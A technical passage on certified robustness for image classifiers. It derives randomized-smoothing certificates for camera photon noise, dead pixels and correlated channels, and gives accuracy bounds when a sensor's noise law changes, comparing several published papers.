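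This limit applies at every point between $x$ and $x'$, so it can be added up along the path without a small-disturbance approximation. Moving the reading by $r$ can change the votes by a Fisher distance of at most $r/\sigma$. For two labels, the Fisher distance from the current votes to a tie is $\pi/2-2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$, which gives the certified radius

$$r = \sigma\left(\frac\pi2-2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}\right).$$

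At a 90% vote share it is $0.93\sigma$, slightly less than the Hellinger radius, and at 99% it is $1.37\sigma$.

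## Photon noise, dead pixels and unequal channels

Gaussian smoothing noise with the same $\sigma$ in every coordinate gives a certified region that is a Euclidean ball, whichever divergence the proof uses. Camera noise is different because bright pixels fluctuate more than dark ones, so five extra photons are easier to detect in a dark pixel than in a bright one. If the sensor's noise replaces the smoothing noise, the divergence method still works, but the shape of the certified region depends on the sensor's noise.

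### Photon noise

In EMVA's model of a pixel, the number of electrons that light frees during an exposure follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The electronics add Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_d^2$, multiply the total by a gain $K$ and round it to a whole grey level. If $\mu_y$ is the mean reading and $\mu_{\text{dark}}$ the mean reading in darkness, the variance in grey levels is

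$$\sigma_y^2 = K(\mu_y-\mu_{\text{dark}}) + K^2\sigma_d^2 + \tfrac{1}{12}.$$

A pixel that detects 1,000 photons on average has photon noise with a standard deviation of about 32 photons, and one that detects 10 has a standard deviation of about 3.

Suppose a device adds no smoothing noise but photographs a still scene many times, runs the base classifier on each exposure and returns the most frequent label. The vote share $p_1$ is the probability that a single exposure gives this label. The certificate below guarantees that the most frequent label stays the same if the scene changes by less than a certain amount. It is an original calculation, not a published result.

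Let pixel $i$ detect $a_i$ photons on average in the first scene and $b_i$ in the second. For one pixel, the overlap of the two Poisson distributions is

$$\sum_{k}\sqrt{\frac{e^{-a}a^k}{k!}\cdot\frac{e^{-b}b^k}{k!}} = e^{-(a+b)/2}\sum_k\frac{(\sqrt{ab})^k}{k!} = e^{-(\sqrt a-\sqrt b)^2/2}.$$

The overlaps of independent pixels multiply, so the squared Hellinger distance between the two scenes' exposures is

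$$H^2 = 1-\exp\!\left(-\frac12\sum_i\big(\sqrt{a_i}-\sqrt{b_i}\big)^2\right).$$

At a 90% vote share, the nearest tie has a squared Hellinger distance of 0.106. By the data-processing inequality, the majority label cannot change while the exponent stays below 0.112, which means

$$\sqrt{\sum_i\big(\sqrt{a_i}-\sqrt{b_i}\big)^2} < 0.47.$$

The certified region is again a Euclidean ball, but its coordinates are the square roots of the intensities.

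| Change in one pixel | Euclidean distance | Hellinger exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 photons | 5 | 0.253 |
| 1,000 to 1,005 photons | 5 | 0.0031 |

The exponents differ by a factor of about 80. At a 90% vote share, the certificate does not cover the first change in even one pixel, but it covers the second in 35 pixels at once.

The Hellinger distance is convenient here, but it doesn't give the tightest bound. At a 99% vote share, it only just certifies the change from 10 to 15 photons. An exact Neyman-Pearson calculation, which assigns the highest photon counts to the rival label, shows that the rival can get at most 21% of the votes. At a 90% vote share, the rival could get up to 57%, so no proof from the vote share alone could cover the same change.

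This certificate needs no model of the electronics. Read noise, row noise, rounding, clipping and debayering all happen after the pixel has counted its photons, so they can form part of the base classifier, provided they depend on the scene only through the counts. Thermal electrons help because they add the same amount to both means, which brings the square roots closer together. The certificate allows a perfectly dark pixel to gain only 0.22 photons on average, but with five thermal electrons it allows a gain of 2.3.

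This certificate is weak because the ball is small. The square root of a photon count has a standard deviation of about one half except at the lowest light levels, so the radius of 0.47 corresponds to the $0.94\sigma$ that the Hellinger distance gave for Gaussian noise. If all 150,528 coordinates of a frame detect 1,000 photons each, brightening the scene by 0.008% reaches the limit. The certificate covers only changes that are hard to detect under photon noise, and the relative change it allows shrinks as the light increases.

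Collecting the votes is also slow. A thousand exposures take 33 seconds at 30 frames a second, and the scene must stay still throughout. Simulated exposures could replace some of the real ones, since *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) shows how to darken raw photographs in software so that their noise matches the model for the darker scene.

A designer who likes the geometry but needs a larger ball can take square roots first and then add ordinary smoothing noise. *RPG-VST* (2026), a method for removing noise from raw photographs, uses a version of the square root that allows for read noise:

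$$T(u) = \frac{2}{K}\sqrt{Ku+\tfrac38K^2+s^2},$$

where $u$ is the reading above black and $s^2$ the variance of the read noise, both in the units of the reading. After this transform, the sensor noise has a standard deviation of about 1 in bright and dark pixels alike. Smoothing noise with $\sigma = 10$ on the new scale and a 90% vote share give a certified radius of 12.8. With negligible read noise, a single pixel at 1,000 photons could then move anywhere between about 640 and 1,440. This is the usual Euclidean certificate in different units, so it holds even if the photon model is wrong.

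### Unequal and correlated channels

The same change of units handles channels with different noise levels. Suppose the smoothing noise is Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma = AA^{\top}$, and write each reading as $x = Au$. In the coordinates $u$, the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 1, so the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies. Translated back, the label is safe while

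$$\sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta} < \frac12\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right).$$

*ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) uses a Lipschitz bound to prove that the certified region is an ellipsoid, longest in the directions where the smoothing noise is strongest. With smoothing noise of 0.01 in one channel and 0.001 in another, a 90% vote share covers an error of 0.0128 in the first channel alone or 0.00128 in the second alone.

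Some papers then give up this advantage by reporting a single Euclidean radius. Hong and Hong (2022), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing*, multiply the usual radius by the smallest $\sigma$ of any coordinate, which is 0.00128 in this example. Eiras and colleagues compare regions by volume, using the geometric mean of the $\sigma$ values. Volume is also a questionable measure for sensors. Two channels with smoothing noise of 0.1 and 10 have the same geometric mean as two channels with 1 each, but the stretched region is useful only if the second sensor is the noisier one.

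Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, extend the change of units to any smoothing noise with a known radius $R$. If an invertible matrix $A$ multiplies the noise, the condition becomes $\|A^{-1}\delta\|_p \le R$. They call $A$ the covariance matrix, but for a single channel it is the standard deviation, not the variance. If a channel has a standard deviation of 10, entering its variance of 100 makes the certified range ten times too large.

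A full noise covariance matrix for a 224 by 224 colour frame has 22.7 billion entries, so Hong and colleagues work with independent coordinates. Row noise can be described with only two numbers, the standard deviation of the independent noise in each coordinate and that of the offset shared by each row. With independent smoothing noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ and a 90% vote share, all 672 numbers in a row can shift together by 6.3 grey levels without changing the prediction. Adding a random offset with a standard deviation of 13 grey levels to each row raises this to 17.5, if the network keeps its 90% share on the striped images.

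Matching the shape of the smoothing noise to that of the sensor noise also restores the bound lost earlier under row noise. If the smoothing noise is distributed like the sensor noise but with 25 times the standard deviation in every direction, the isoperimetric argument again gives a failure probability below $10^{-38}$ for a median share of 70%. But for row errors of 5 grey levels, the smoothing noise must include stripes with a standard deviation of about 128 grey levels, and few networks would keep a 70% share under them.

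### Dead pixels

A dead pixel can change one coordinate by the full range from white to black and leave the others unchanged, so the natural measure is the number of changed coordinates, often written $\ell_0$. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, use smoothing noise designed for this measure. Each coordinate keeps its value with probability $\kappa$ and takes each of the other 255 grey levels with probability $\beta = (1-\kappa)/255$.

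Suppose one coordinate of the reading changes. With $\kappa = 0.2$, the changed value survives in only a fifth of the noisy copies, so at most about a fifth of the votes can switch. For $\kappa$ up to one half, the exact condition for keeping the label is

$$p_1 > \tfrac12+\kappa-\beta,$$

or 69.7% in this case. With $\kappa = 0.8$ the images are much easier to recognise, but a certificate for a single changed coordinate needs a vote share of 99.95%.

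For more changed coordinates, Lee and colleagues sort all possible noisy images into groups with the same probability ratio and apply the Neyman-Pearson argument to the groups. The probabilities are too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent, so the program uses very large whole numbers. On ImageNet the calculation takes about four days for each $\kappa$ and each number of changed coordinates. It doesn't depend on the network, so its result can be reused for any classifier that takes images of that size.

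They compared this noise with Gaussian smoothing on the ResNet-50 architecture that Cohen and colleagues used. A change of $r$ coordinates has a Euclidean length of at most $\sqrt r$, so a Euclidean certificate of at least that radius covers it. The table gives the certified accuracy on ImageNet at the best noise setting for each $r$.

| Changed coordinates | Keep-or-replace noise | Gaussian noise |
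|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.8% | 37.2% |
| 2 | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| 3 | 33.8% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 23.4% | 17.0% |
| 7 | 17.6% | 13.8% |

The certificates understate robustness to changes in more than one coordinate. On black-and-white MNIST digits, Lee and colleagues checked every possible change of one or two pixels. The smoothed classifier withstood all two-pixel changes on 92.6% of the test images, but the certificate proved this for only 77.4%.

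Seven coordinates are few for a camera. In a finished colour image, one dead pixel affects at least three numbers, and debayering spreads the error to neighbouring pixels. Adding the noise to the raw frame avoids this, because debayering then counts as part of the base classifier. Even so, a one-megapixel sensor with one defect per 100,000 pixels has ten defects. The certificate also applies only to two frames that are identical everywhere else, so it can show that the label would have been the same if the dead pixels had worked during that exposure. It doesn't cover a second exposure, in which photon noise changes nearly every coordinate.

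In its standard, EMVA asks for histograms of how far pixels deviate from the mean. It sets no threshold for a defective pixel, since applications differ. An engineer can use the histograms to find how many changed coordinates a certificate would have to cover.

### Laplace, uniform and other noise shapes

The $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the sizes of the errors, suits a hot pixel that is only moderately too bright. Yang and colleagues derived certificates for many noise shapes, and Hong and colleagues list the formulas. The table uses three of these formulas, with each noise distribution scaled to a standard deviation of 1 per coordinate. The last column again uses the share that 100,000 unanimous draws guarantee.

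| Smoothing noise | $\ell_1$ radius at $p_1 = 90\%$ | 99% | 99.993% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.39 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| Gaussian | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.81 |
| Laplace | 1.14 | 2.77 | 6.28 |

Uniform noise certifies the largest radius when 90% of the votes agree, but the smallest when 99% do. If one coordinate shifts by the full width of the noise, the noisy copies of the two readings no longer overlap, so the votes at one reading give no information about the other. Even a unanimous vote certifies at most half that width, or 1.73, because at that shift half of the shifted reading's noisy copies lie outside the range of the original's. Laplace noise has no such limit, which makes it attractive for a few large errors if the network can vote almost unanimously.

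When every coordinate shifts at once, uniform noise certifies a much smaller shift than Gaussian noise. For a 224 by 224 colour frame, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a certified shift of 0.0015 grey levels for uniform noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a 90% vote share. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation and vote share certifies 0.42 grey levels.

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, treat many noise shapes together. Their theorem concerns exponential families, distributions whose density has the form

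$$\exp\big(\langle t(z),\theta\rangle-u(\theta)+k(z)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ contains the parameters, $t$ and $k$ are fixed functions, and $u$ makes the total probability equal 1. If shifting the noise can change $t$ and $k$ only by a bounded amount, it can change the density only by a bounded factor, which bounds the Rényi divergence of every order.

For Laplace noise with scale $\lambda$, a shift $\delta$ changes the density by a factor of at most $e^{\|\delta\|_1/\lambda}$. The share of all rival labels together can grow by no more than this factor, so it stays below one half while

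$$\|\delta\|_1 < -\lambda\ln\big(2(1-p_1)\big).$$

This is the Laplace formula used for the table. For Gaussian noise, $t$ contains $z^2$, and the change in $z^2$ from a fixed shift grows without limit as $z$ grows, so Pinot and colleagues need a separate bound. That bound uses only the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which shrinks the ellipsoid to the ball inside it.

Photon noise belongs to an exponential family too, but the theorem for added noise does not fit it, because a change in the scene alters $\theta$ itself. The Hellinger overlap still has a simple form for every such family:

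$$\exp\!\left(u\!\left(\frac{\theta+\theta'}{2}\right)-\frac{u(\theta)+u(\theta')}{2}\right).$$

Setting $\theta = \ln a$ and $u(\theta) = e^\theta$ gives the photon formula. In a radar image with speckle, where pixel intensity follows an exponential distribution with mean $a$, the overlap is $2\sqrt{ab}/(a+b)$. This depends only on the ratio of the two means, so a 90% vote share allows one pixel to become brighter or darker by a factor of up to 2.6 at any intensity. The natural scale is the square root for photon counts and the logarithm for speckle.

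A device often has time for only one exposure, so a majority vote over many noisy copies is of little use. Pinot and colleagues (2019) study this case, in which the classifier returns the label of a single noisy copy. They bound the loss of accuracy under attack with a formula that involves the entropy of the votes. The bound is loose for small disturbances. If the votes split 90 to 10, for example, it allows a loss of 28 percentage points even with no disturbance.

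Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, replace it with the total variation distance, which is zero when there is no disturbance. For pixel values from −1 to 1, Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5 and a disturbance of Euclidean length 0.5, accuracy falls by at most 38 percentage points. This is consistent with their CIFAR-10 results, where accuracy is above 82% without an attack and guaranteed to be at least 45% under one.

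For photon noise, the corresponding limit on the change in any label's share is

$$\sqrt{1-\exp\!\Big(-\sum_i\big(\sqrt{a_i}-\sqrt{b_i}\big)^2\Big)}.$$

A distance of 0.1 in square-root intensities can therefore cost at most 10 percentage points of accuracy on a single exposure.

### When the smoothing noise depends on the reading

If $\sigma$ is chosen separately for each image, weak noise can preserve the label of an image close to the decision boundary, while strong noise could give an easy image a larger radius. The problem is that a disturbed image may then have a different $\sigma$ from the original, so the two clouds of noisy copies differ in size as well as position.

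Suppose the position does not change at all and the variances have ratio $v$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the clouds is

$$\frac d2\,(v-1-\ln v).$$

For 150,528 coordinates and a variance difference of 1%, this is about 3.7 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A 90% vote share tolerates only 0.51 nats. A variance difference of 0.37% uses up that whole allowance, leaving nothing for an actual disturbance.

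Because noise in many dimensions has an almost fixed length, one noisy copy of a large image is enough to estimate $\sigma$ to within about 0.2%, and a badly behaved base classifier could choose its label using that estimate. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the worst-case region changes from a half-space to a ball if the second reading has the smaller $\sigma$, and to the outside of a ball if it has the larger one.

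They also calculate how similar the two values of $\sigma$ must be for any certificate to be possible. At a 90% vote share, the second reading's $\sigma$, which is the smaller, must be at least 94.6% of the first for MNIST, 97.3% for CIFAR-10 and 99.7% for a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels. These limits apply at zero distance, so a useful radius requires the values to be even closer.

Several published methods ignored this problem, and Súkeník and colleagues call those methods' results untrustworthy. The noise generator of Hong and Hong has the same problem, because it computes a mean and a variance for each pixel from the image, while the theorem behind the certificate assumes both stay fixed as the image changes. The radius they report on ImageNet, 3.73 at 20% certified accuracy, up from 1.92, is therefore not guaranteed for a device that computes new noise settings for every frame.

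Súkeník and colleagues' method lets $\sigma$ vary only slowly, by at most 1 or 2% per unit of distance. It sets $\sigma$ from an image's average distance to its 20 nearest training images. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the method beat a constant $\sigma$ when the noise was weak, mostly by certifying larger radii for easy images, but it generally did worse when the noise was stronger. Numerical problems prevented its use on ImageNet.

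### Keeping the variance constant nearby

A way round the problem is to let $\sigma$ differ between distant images but keep it exactly constant around each one. Older methods did this by storing a region for every image they had certified, so the answer for a new image could depend on earlier ones. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, need no such memory because they use smoothing twice:

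1. A first network looks at noisy copies of the image and votes for a value of $\sigma$ from a short list, such as 0.5 or 1. Its own smoothing noise is the same for all images, so the usual theorem gives a radius $R_\sigma$ within which the choice cannot change.
2. A second network classifies the image with smoothing noise of the chosen $\sigma$, which gives the usual radius $R_c$ for the label.

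The certified radius is the smaller of $R_\sigma$ and $R_c$. Every reading within this radius gets the same $\sigma$, so no difference in variance weakens the certificate. Either vote can produce a false certificate, and the two error rates add. Splitting a total error rate of 0.001 equally between the votes lowers the largest radius that 10,000 draws can certify only from $3.20\sigma$ to $3.17\sigma$.

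Keeping $\sigma$ constant throughout the ball avoids the limits that Súkeník and colleagues found. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a proof based on the Lipschitz bound, but the original half-space proof works just as well once the first vote has fixed $\sigma$.

The ImageNet experiment compared the method with two fixed noise levels and with Multiscale, an earlier method that tries several noise levels in turn. The table gives certified accuracy with 10,000 draws.

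| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed $\sigma = 0.5$ | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed $\sigma = 1$ | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Dual smoothing beats Multiscale at the three middle radii, by a relative 17% at radius 1. But at every radius in the table, one of the two fixed settings does better, even though Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier only for their own method. An engineer who knows the required radius should choose the fixed $\sigma$ that does best there. The method is useful for a device that needs good accuracy at small radii and some protection at large ones.

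On CIFAR-10, dual smoothing certified 6.65% of the images at radius 2, compared with 4.89% for the best fixed setting. At radius 0.5, it certified 45%, compared with 57% for the fixed setting. Dual smoothing took 22.6 seconds to certify one image, instead of 14.1.

Dual smoothing controls only the noise that the designer adds. The variance of photon noise rises with each pixel's brightness, and software cannot hold it constant in the raw counts. The square-root transform is the better remedy for photon noise because it makes the noise variance nearly uniform before smoothing.

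### What the sensor's noise law has to satisfy

Certificates based on the sensor's own noise require knowing how that noise is distributed. Photon counts follow a Poisson distribution for physical reasons, but the gain that converts grey levels into photons has to be measured. A 10% error in the gain changes distances in square-root intensities by about 5%. Other noise in the camera is harder to model. *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025) fits the noise of individual pixels and finds that this usually works better than one fit for the whole frame, because the variance differs from pixel to pixel. According to *Rethinking Noise Synthesis and Modeling in Raw Denoising* (2021), the processing inside a camera makes it too complicated to model every source of noise.

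The photon formula also multiplies the overlaps of separate pixels, so their photon counts must be independent. Row noise from the electronics doesn't violate this requirement because it enters after the count. The Clopper-Pearson bound on the vote share also requires independent exposures, and a slow drift in temperature or lighting would make them dependent.

Finally, the two noise laws must overlap, and some divergences need more overlap than others. If a pixel receives no light in the first scene and 0.1 photons on average in the second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the second law from the first is infinite, while the Hellinger exponent is only 0.05. The covariance formula fails in a similar way for pure row noise, which can never produce an error in just one pixel, so the matrix $\Sigma$ has no inverse. Hong and colleagues suggest adding a small amount to the diagonal of $\Sigma$,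 which restores the certificate but allows only very small errors in the directions row noise does not reach.

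## A replaced or ageing sensor: bounds on accuracy when the noise law changes

Suppose a classifier gets 5% of its test frames wrong, and then its camera is replaced or develops hot pixels with age. Certificates for single readings do not bound the new error rate, because each covers one scene and none involves the correct label. A bound on the new error rate has to compare $P$, the population of labelled readings that supplied the test frames, with $Q$, the population that the changed sensor produces. If the distance between $P$ and $Q$ is small enough, the error rate under $P$ limits the error rate under $Q$.

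### A bound from the Hellinger distance

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, bound the expected loss, which is the average penalty per reading, and treat the network as a black box. The penalty must lie between 0 and some maximum $M$. Let $m$ be its mean and $v$ its variance under $P$. For every $Q$ within a Hellinger distance $\rho$ of $P$, the expected loss is at most

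$$m+2\sin\varphi\cos\varphi\,\sqrt v+\sin^2\!\varphi\left(M-m-\frac{v}{M-m}\right), \qquad \cos\varphi = 1-\rho^2.$$

The theorem has two conditions. The loss needs a maximum because $Q$ could otherwise put a little extra probability on a rare reading with an enormous penalty. The distance also needs a limit:

$$1-\rho^2 \ge \sqrt{\frac{v}{v+(M-m)^2}}.$$

The bound is smaller when the loss varies less. With $M = 1$, $m = 0.05$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the bound is 0.129 if every loss is either 0 or 1, but 0.083 if the losses have a standard deviation of 0.05.

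The theorem has a short geometric proof for plain error rates, where the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The proof represents each population by the square root of its probability density, which is a vector of length 1.

1. The inner product of the vectors for $P$ and $Q$ is $1-H^2$, so the angle between them is $\arccos(1-H^2)$.
2. Split the vector for $P$ into a part for wrongly labelled readings and a part for correctly labelled ones. The first part has length $\sqrt\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate. The vector is therefore at an angle of $\arcsin\sqrt\varepsilon$ from the nearest vector with no errors.
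3. Moving from $P$ to $Q$ can increase that angle by no more than the angle between them.

The new error rate $\varepsilon'$ therefore satisfies

$$\varepsilon' \le \sin^2\!\left(\arcsin\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\arccos(1-H^2)\right),$$

as long as the two angles add up to at most 90 degrees, which is the same as $H^2 \le 1-\sqrt\varepsilon$. Beyond that point, the error rate could be 100%. With 5% error and $H = 0.1$, the angles are 12.92 and 8.11 degrees, and the bound is $\sin^2(21.03°)$, or 12.9%.

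| Error before the change | $H = 0.05$ | $H = 0.1$ | $H = 0.2$ | $H = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 5.7% | 14.0% | 53.7% |
| 5% | 8.5% | 12.9% | 23.8% | 66.0% |
| 16% | 21.5% | 27.6% | 41.0% | 82.1% |

These figures are the best possible given only $\varepsilon$ and $H$, because a population that contains more of the readings the network gets wrong can reach them exactly. But a Hellinger distance of 0.1 is a very small change for a sensor. A single pixel whose misfire rate rises from 10% to 20% is enough to produce it.

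### The ImageNet experiments

Weber and colleagues applied the theorem to EfficientNet-B7, a large image network, on ImageNet, and to language models that classify restaurant reviews and sentence pairs. Earlier methods required a smooth loss and had been applied only to small data sets. The certificates hold with 99% confidence and are plotted for Hellinger distances up to 0.2. EfficientNet-B7 misclassifies about 16% of ImageNet photographs, which gives an upper bound of 41% on its error at a distance of 0.2. The lower bound is 1.6%, because a change in the population can also make the task easier.

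To work from $n$ test readings, Weber and colleagues add a safety margin to the observed mean and another to the observed standard deviation. The formula in the main text appears to leave out the margin for the mean. At $\rho = 0$ it gives the observed average loss, which the true average exceeds about half the time. Adding both margins, as the appendix describes, fixes this. For error rates, a simpler method is to put a Clopper-Pearson upper limit directly into the short form, which works because the short form increases with $\varepsilon$. With 500 errors in 10,000 test readings and $H = 0.1$, this method gives 13.7% at 99% confidence, compared with 15.3% from the corrected formula.

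Two further experiments compare the bounds with measured error rates. In the first, Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 random changes in how often each class occurs, and the errors stayed well within the bounds. This is unsurprising, because random changes rarely produce the worst case and the bounds also cover every other kind of change.

The second experiment used MNIST digits, coloured green for 0 to 4 and red for 5 to 9. The network learned to sort the digits into these two groups by colour alone. Weber and colleagues then mixed in digits with the colours exchanged. The bound followed the measured error closely because of the experiment's design. If a share $1-\gamma$ of the digits has exchanged colours, then $1-H^2 = \sqrt\gamma$. If the network made no errors beforehand, the formula gives a bound of exactly $1-\gamma$, which is also the actual error rate if the network gets every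 recoloured digit wrong.

### One per cent more noise

Hellinger distances grow quickly when many pixels change. Weber and colleagues encounter the same growth on a smaller scale with the AUC score, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The score depends on two independent readings, so a distance of 0.1 for each becomes 0.141 for the pair.

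Let the noise in each coordinate of a camera frame be independent and Gaussian, and let its variance grow by a factor $w$. The value of $1-H^2$ for one coordinate is

$$\left(\frac{4w}{(1+w)^2}\right)^{1/4}.$$

For a 1% rise in noise variance, the Hellinger affinity for each coordinate is only about 6 in a million below 1. The product over 150,528 coordinates is 0.394, so $H = 0.78$. If the error rate was 5% before the change, the bound guarantees only that the new rate is at most 97%. Yet the standard deviation of the noise has grown only from, say, 5 grey levels to 5.025, which would not noticeably affect any ordinary network.

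Most of this pessimism would remain under any other distance measure, because a classifier could detect the change from the length of the noise vector, as it could with smoothing noise that depends on the reading. Suppose a classifier has access to the clean scene and errs whenever that length is in the top 5% under the original noise. A 1% rise in variance then raises its error rate from 5% to 86%. When the scene is known, therefore, no certificate that treats the network as a black box could guarantee much for this change.

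The calculation compares two noise laws around one known scene, but a real network receives frames without the clean scene, and the theorem uses the distance between two populations of frames. Variation between scenes masks part of the change in noise, so 0.78 is an upper bound on that distance. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the scenes themselves vary like independent Gaussian noise with 99 times the variance of the sensor noise. The total variance then rises by only 0.01%, the distance falls to 0.01, and the bound on the error rate falls to 5.6%. Real photographs are much smoother. In a clear sky, for example, neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, so the noise remains visible. The true distance for a camera is below 0.78, but there is no practical way to calculate it.

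### Moving frames instead of comparing probabilities

A Wasserstein bound depends on how far the readings move, so it can still be useful when every pixel shifts slightly, provided smoothing limits how fast the output can change. Yang, Xiang and colleagues applied this idea early on in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (2020). They show that Gaussian smoothing noise limits how fast the slope of the average loss can change, even for ReLU networks, and use this to bound the worst loss over a Wasserstein ball and to train against it. Their distance limit has to cover both the smoothing noise and the change of population, so the smoothing noise uses up part of it even if the sensor doesn't change.

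Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, give a more direct bound on accuracy. Like the randomized classifiers of Pinot and colleagues, theirs labels a single noisy copy of each reading. The proof has three steps:

1. Pair each reading from $P$ with a reading from $Q$ that has the same correct label. The Wasserstein distance $\epsilon$ is the smallest average distance that any such pairing achieves.
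2. For two readings a distance $t$ apart, the chances of a correct label differ by at most the total variation distance between their clouds of noisy copies. For Gaussian noise this is $\psi(t) = 2\Phi(t/2\sigma)-1$.
3. Average over the pairs. Because $\psi$ curves downwards, the average of $\psi(t)$ is at most $\psi$ of the average distance.

Accuracy therefore changes by at most $\psi(\epsilon)$.

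Pinot and colleagues found this limit for disturbances of one fixed length. Kumar and colleagues extend it to populations in which some readings move far and others not at all. Certifying a whole population with 100,000 samples takes about 25 seconds, roughly what ordinary smoothing needs for one image.

For the camera with 1% more noise variance, stretching the noise in each old frame by 0.5% gives it the new law. At $\tau = 0.02$ this moves a frame by only 0.039, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ accuracy falls by at most 3.1 percentage points. The table compares the two bounds for this change and three others, each starting from 5% error.

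| Change in the camera | Hellinger distance | Error at most | Average distance moved | Error at most, $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance up by 1% | 0.78 | 97% | 0.039 | 8.1% |
| Black level up by 0.1 grey levels | above 0.99 | no bound | 0.15 | 17% |
| One coordinate stuck at white | above 0.94 | no bound | 0.5 | 43% |
| One frame in 1,000 completely black | 0.022 | 6.5% | 0.19 | 20% |

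The first two Hellinger distances are for a known scene, so mixing over scenes could reduce them. The third is a real failure, because if a coordinate used to read white in 1% of frames and now always does, that change alone puts the populations at least 0.94 apart in Hellinger distance. (The movement of 0.5 assumes that the coordinate used to average half of full brightness.) Kumar and colleagues criticize divergences for failing when two populations do not overlap, but they go too far by making this lack of overlap part of the definition of an out-of-distribution shift, because an aged camera can produce mostly the same frames as before, plus a few bad ones.

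The black frames in the last row reverse the ranking. They are rare, so the Hellinger distance is small, but each is about 194 away from a normal frame, which raises the average movement. Total variation gives the best bound here, limiting the error to 5.1%. Kumar and colleagues' proof gives the same figure if the designer stops before step 3, because $\psi$ never exceeds 1 and only one frame in 1,000 moves.

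The last column is more restrictive than it appears, because the 5% must be the error rate with smoothing noise already present. The Hellinger columns apply to any classifier, with or without smoothing.

Total variation gives a loose bound in step 2 when errors are rare, just as it gave small radii for decisive votes. If every reading moves by the same length $r$, the half-space bound still holds after averaging, and the error is at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)+r/\sigma)$. For the black-level drift, this lowers the bound from 17% to 9.0%.

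Smoothing can also make the Hellinger bound useful. This original calculation assumes independent Gaussian sensor noise. With $\tau = 0.02$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, a 1% rise in the sensor's variance raises the variance of the combined noise by only 0.0016%. Smoothing therefore reduces the Hellinger distance for the whole frame from 0.78 to 0.0015, and the bound on the error rate from 97% to 5.1%. Even if the sensor noise doubles, the error rate stays below 58%. The Wasserstein bound gives no useful limit in that case, because each frame moves by 7.8.

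*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) gives a certificate for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a series of actions that earn rewards. The certificate starts from a limit $\epsilon$ on the length of the disturbance. Gaussian smoothing converts this into a limit of $\psi(\epsilon)$ on total variation, with the same function $\psi$ as before, or into limits on all the hockey-stick divergences for a tighter result. The derivation assumes that only the first reading is wrong, but a worn sensor disturbs every reading, and the errors add up. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a disturbance of length 0.1 in one reading gives a total variation of 8%. The same disturbance in each of 100 readings has a combined Euclidean length of 1 and gives a total variation of 68%.

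### Choosing what counts as a short move

A Wasserstein distance is built on a ground distance, which measures how far apart two single readings are. The designer has to choose the ground distance before the sensor changes. Euclidean distance between pixels works badly for colour. If a camera loses 10% of its sensitivity to red, a 224 by 224 frame with a typical red level of 0.5 moves by 11 in Euclidean distance, and no useful guarantee remains at $\sigma = 0.5$.

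Kumar and colleagues instead measure how much the colours of the first image must be adjusted to produce the second. Their colour shift multiplies the three channels by $2^{\theta_R}$, $2^{\theta_G}$ and $2^{\theta_B}$, then rescales the image so that its brightest value is 1. The distance is the Euclidean length of $\theta$, and the smoothing noise is added to $\theta$ rather than to the pixels. A 10% loss of red is then a distance of at most 0.15. With smoothing noise of 10, one of the settings they tested, this loss lowers accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points.

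They tested three kinds of shift on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110:

- Colour: Gaussian noise on $\theta$, as above. A standard deviation of 10 means ten doublings, so one channel usually far outshines the other two. Keeping a single channel at random works as well in principle, because rescaling then removes the colour shift entirely. It gives a certified accuracy of 87.1% for colour shifts of any size.
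- Hue: a random rotation of all hues around the full colour circle. A further rotation makes no difference to the result, so the certified accuracy does not depend on the size of the shift.
- Brightness and saturation: uniform noise of width $a$ on two parameters. An average shift of $\epsilon$, measured in the $\ell_1$ norm, costs at most $\epsilon/a$, which is 8.3 points for a shift of 1 and the largest width they plot, 12.

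These guarantees apply to a drift in gain or white balance only if nothing else about the image changes, because the distance is infinite unless some colour adjustment turns the first image into exactly the second. A real sensor that loses red sensitivity also has different photon noise and rounds its readings differently, so the certificate does not strictly apply to it. A ground distance that allowed a colour adjustment plus a small pixel error would be more realistic, but Kumar and colleagues did not test one. They acknowledge that fixed distances of this kind may not describe complicated changes such as weather.

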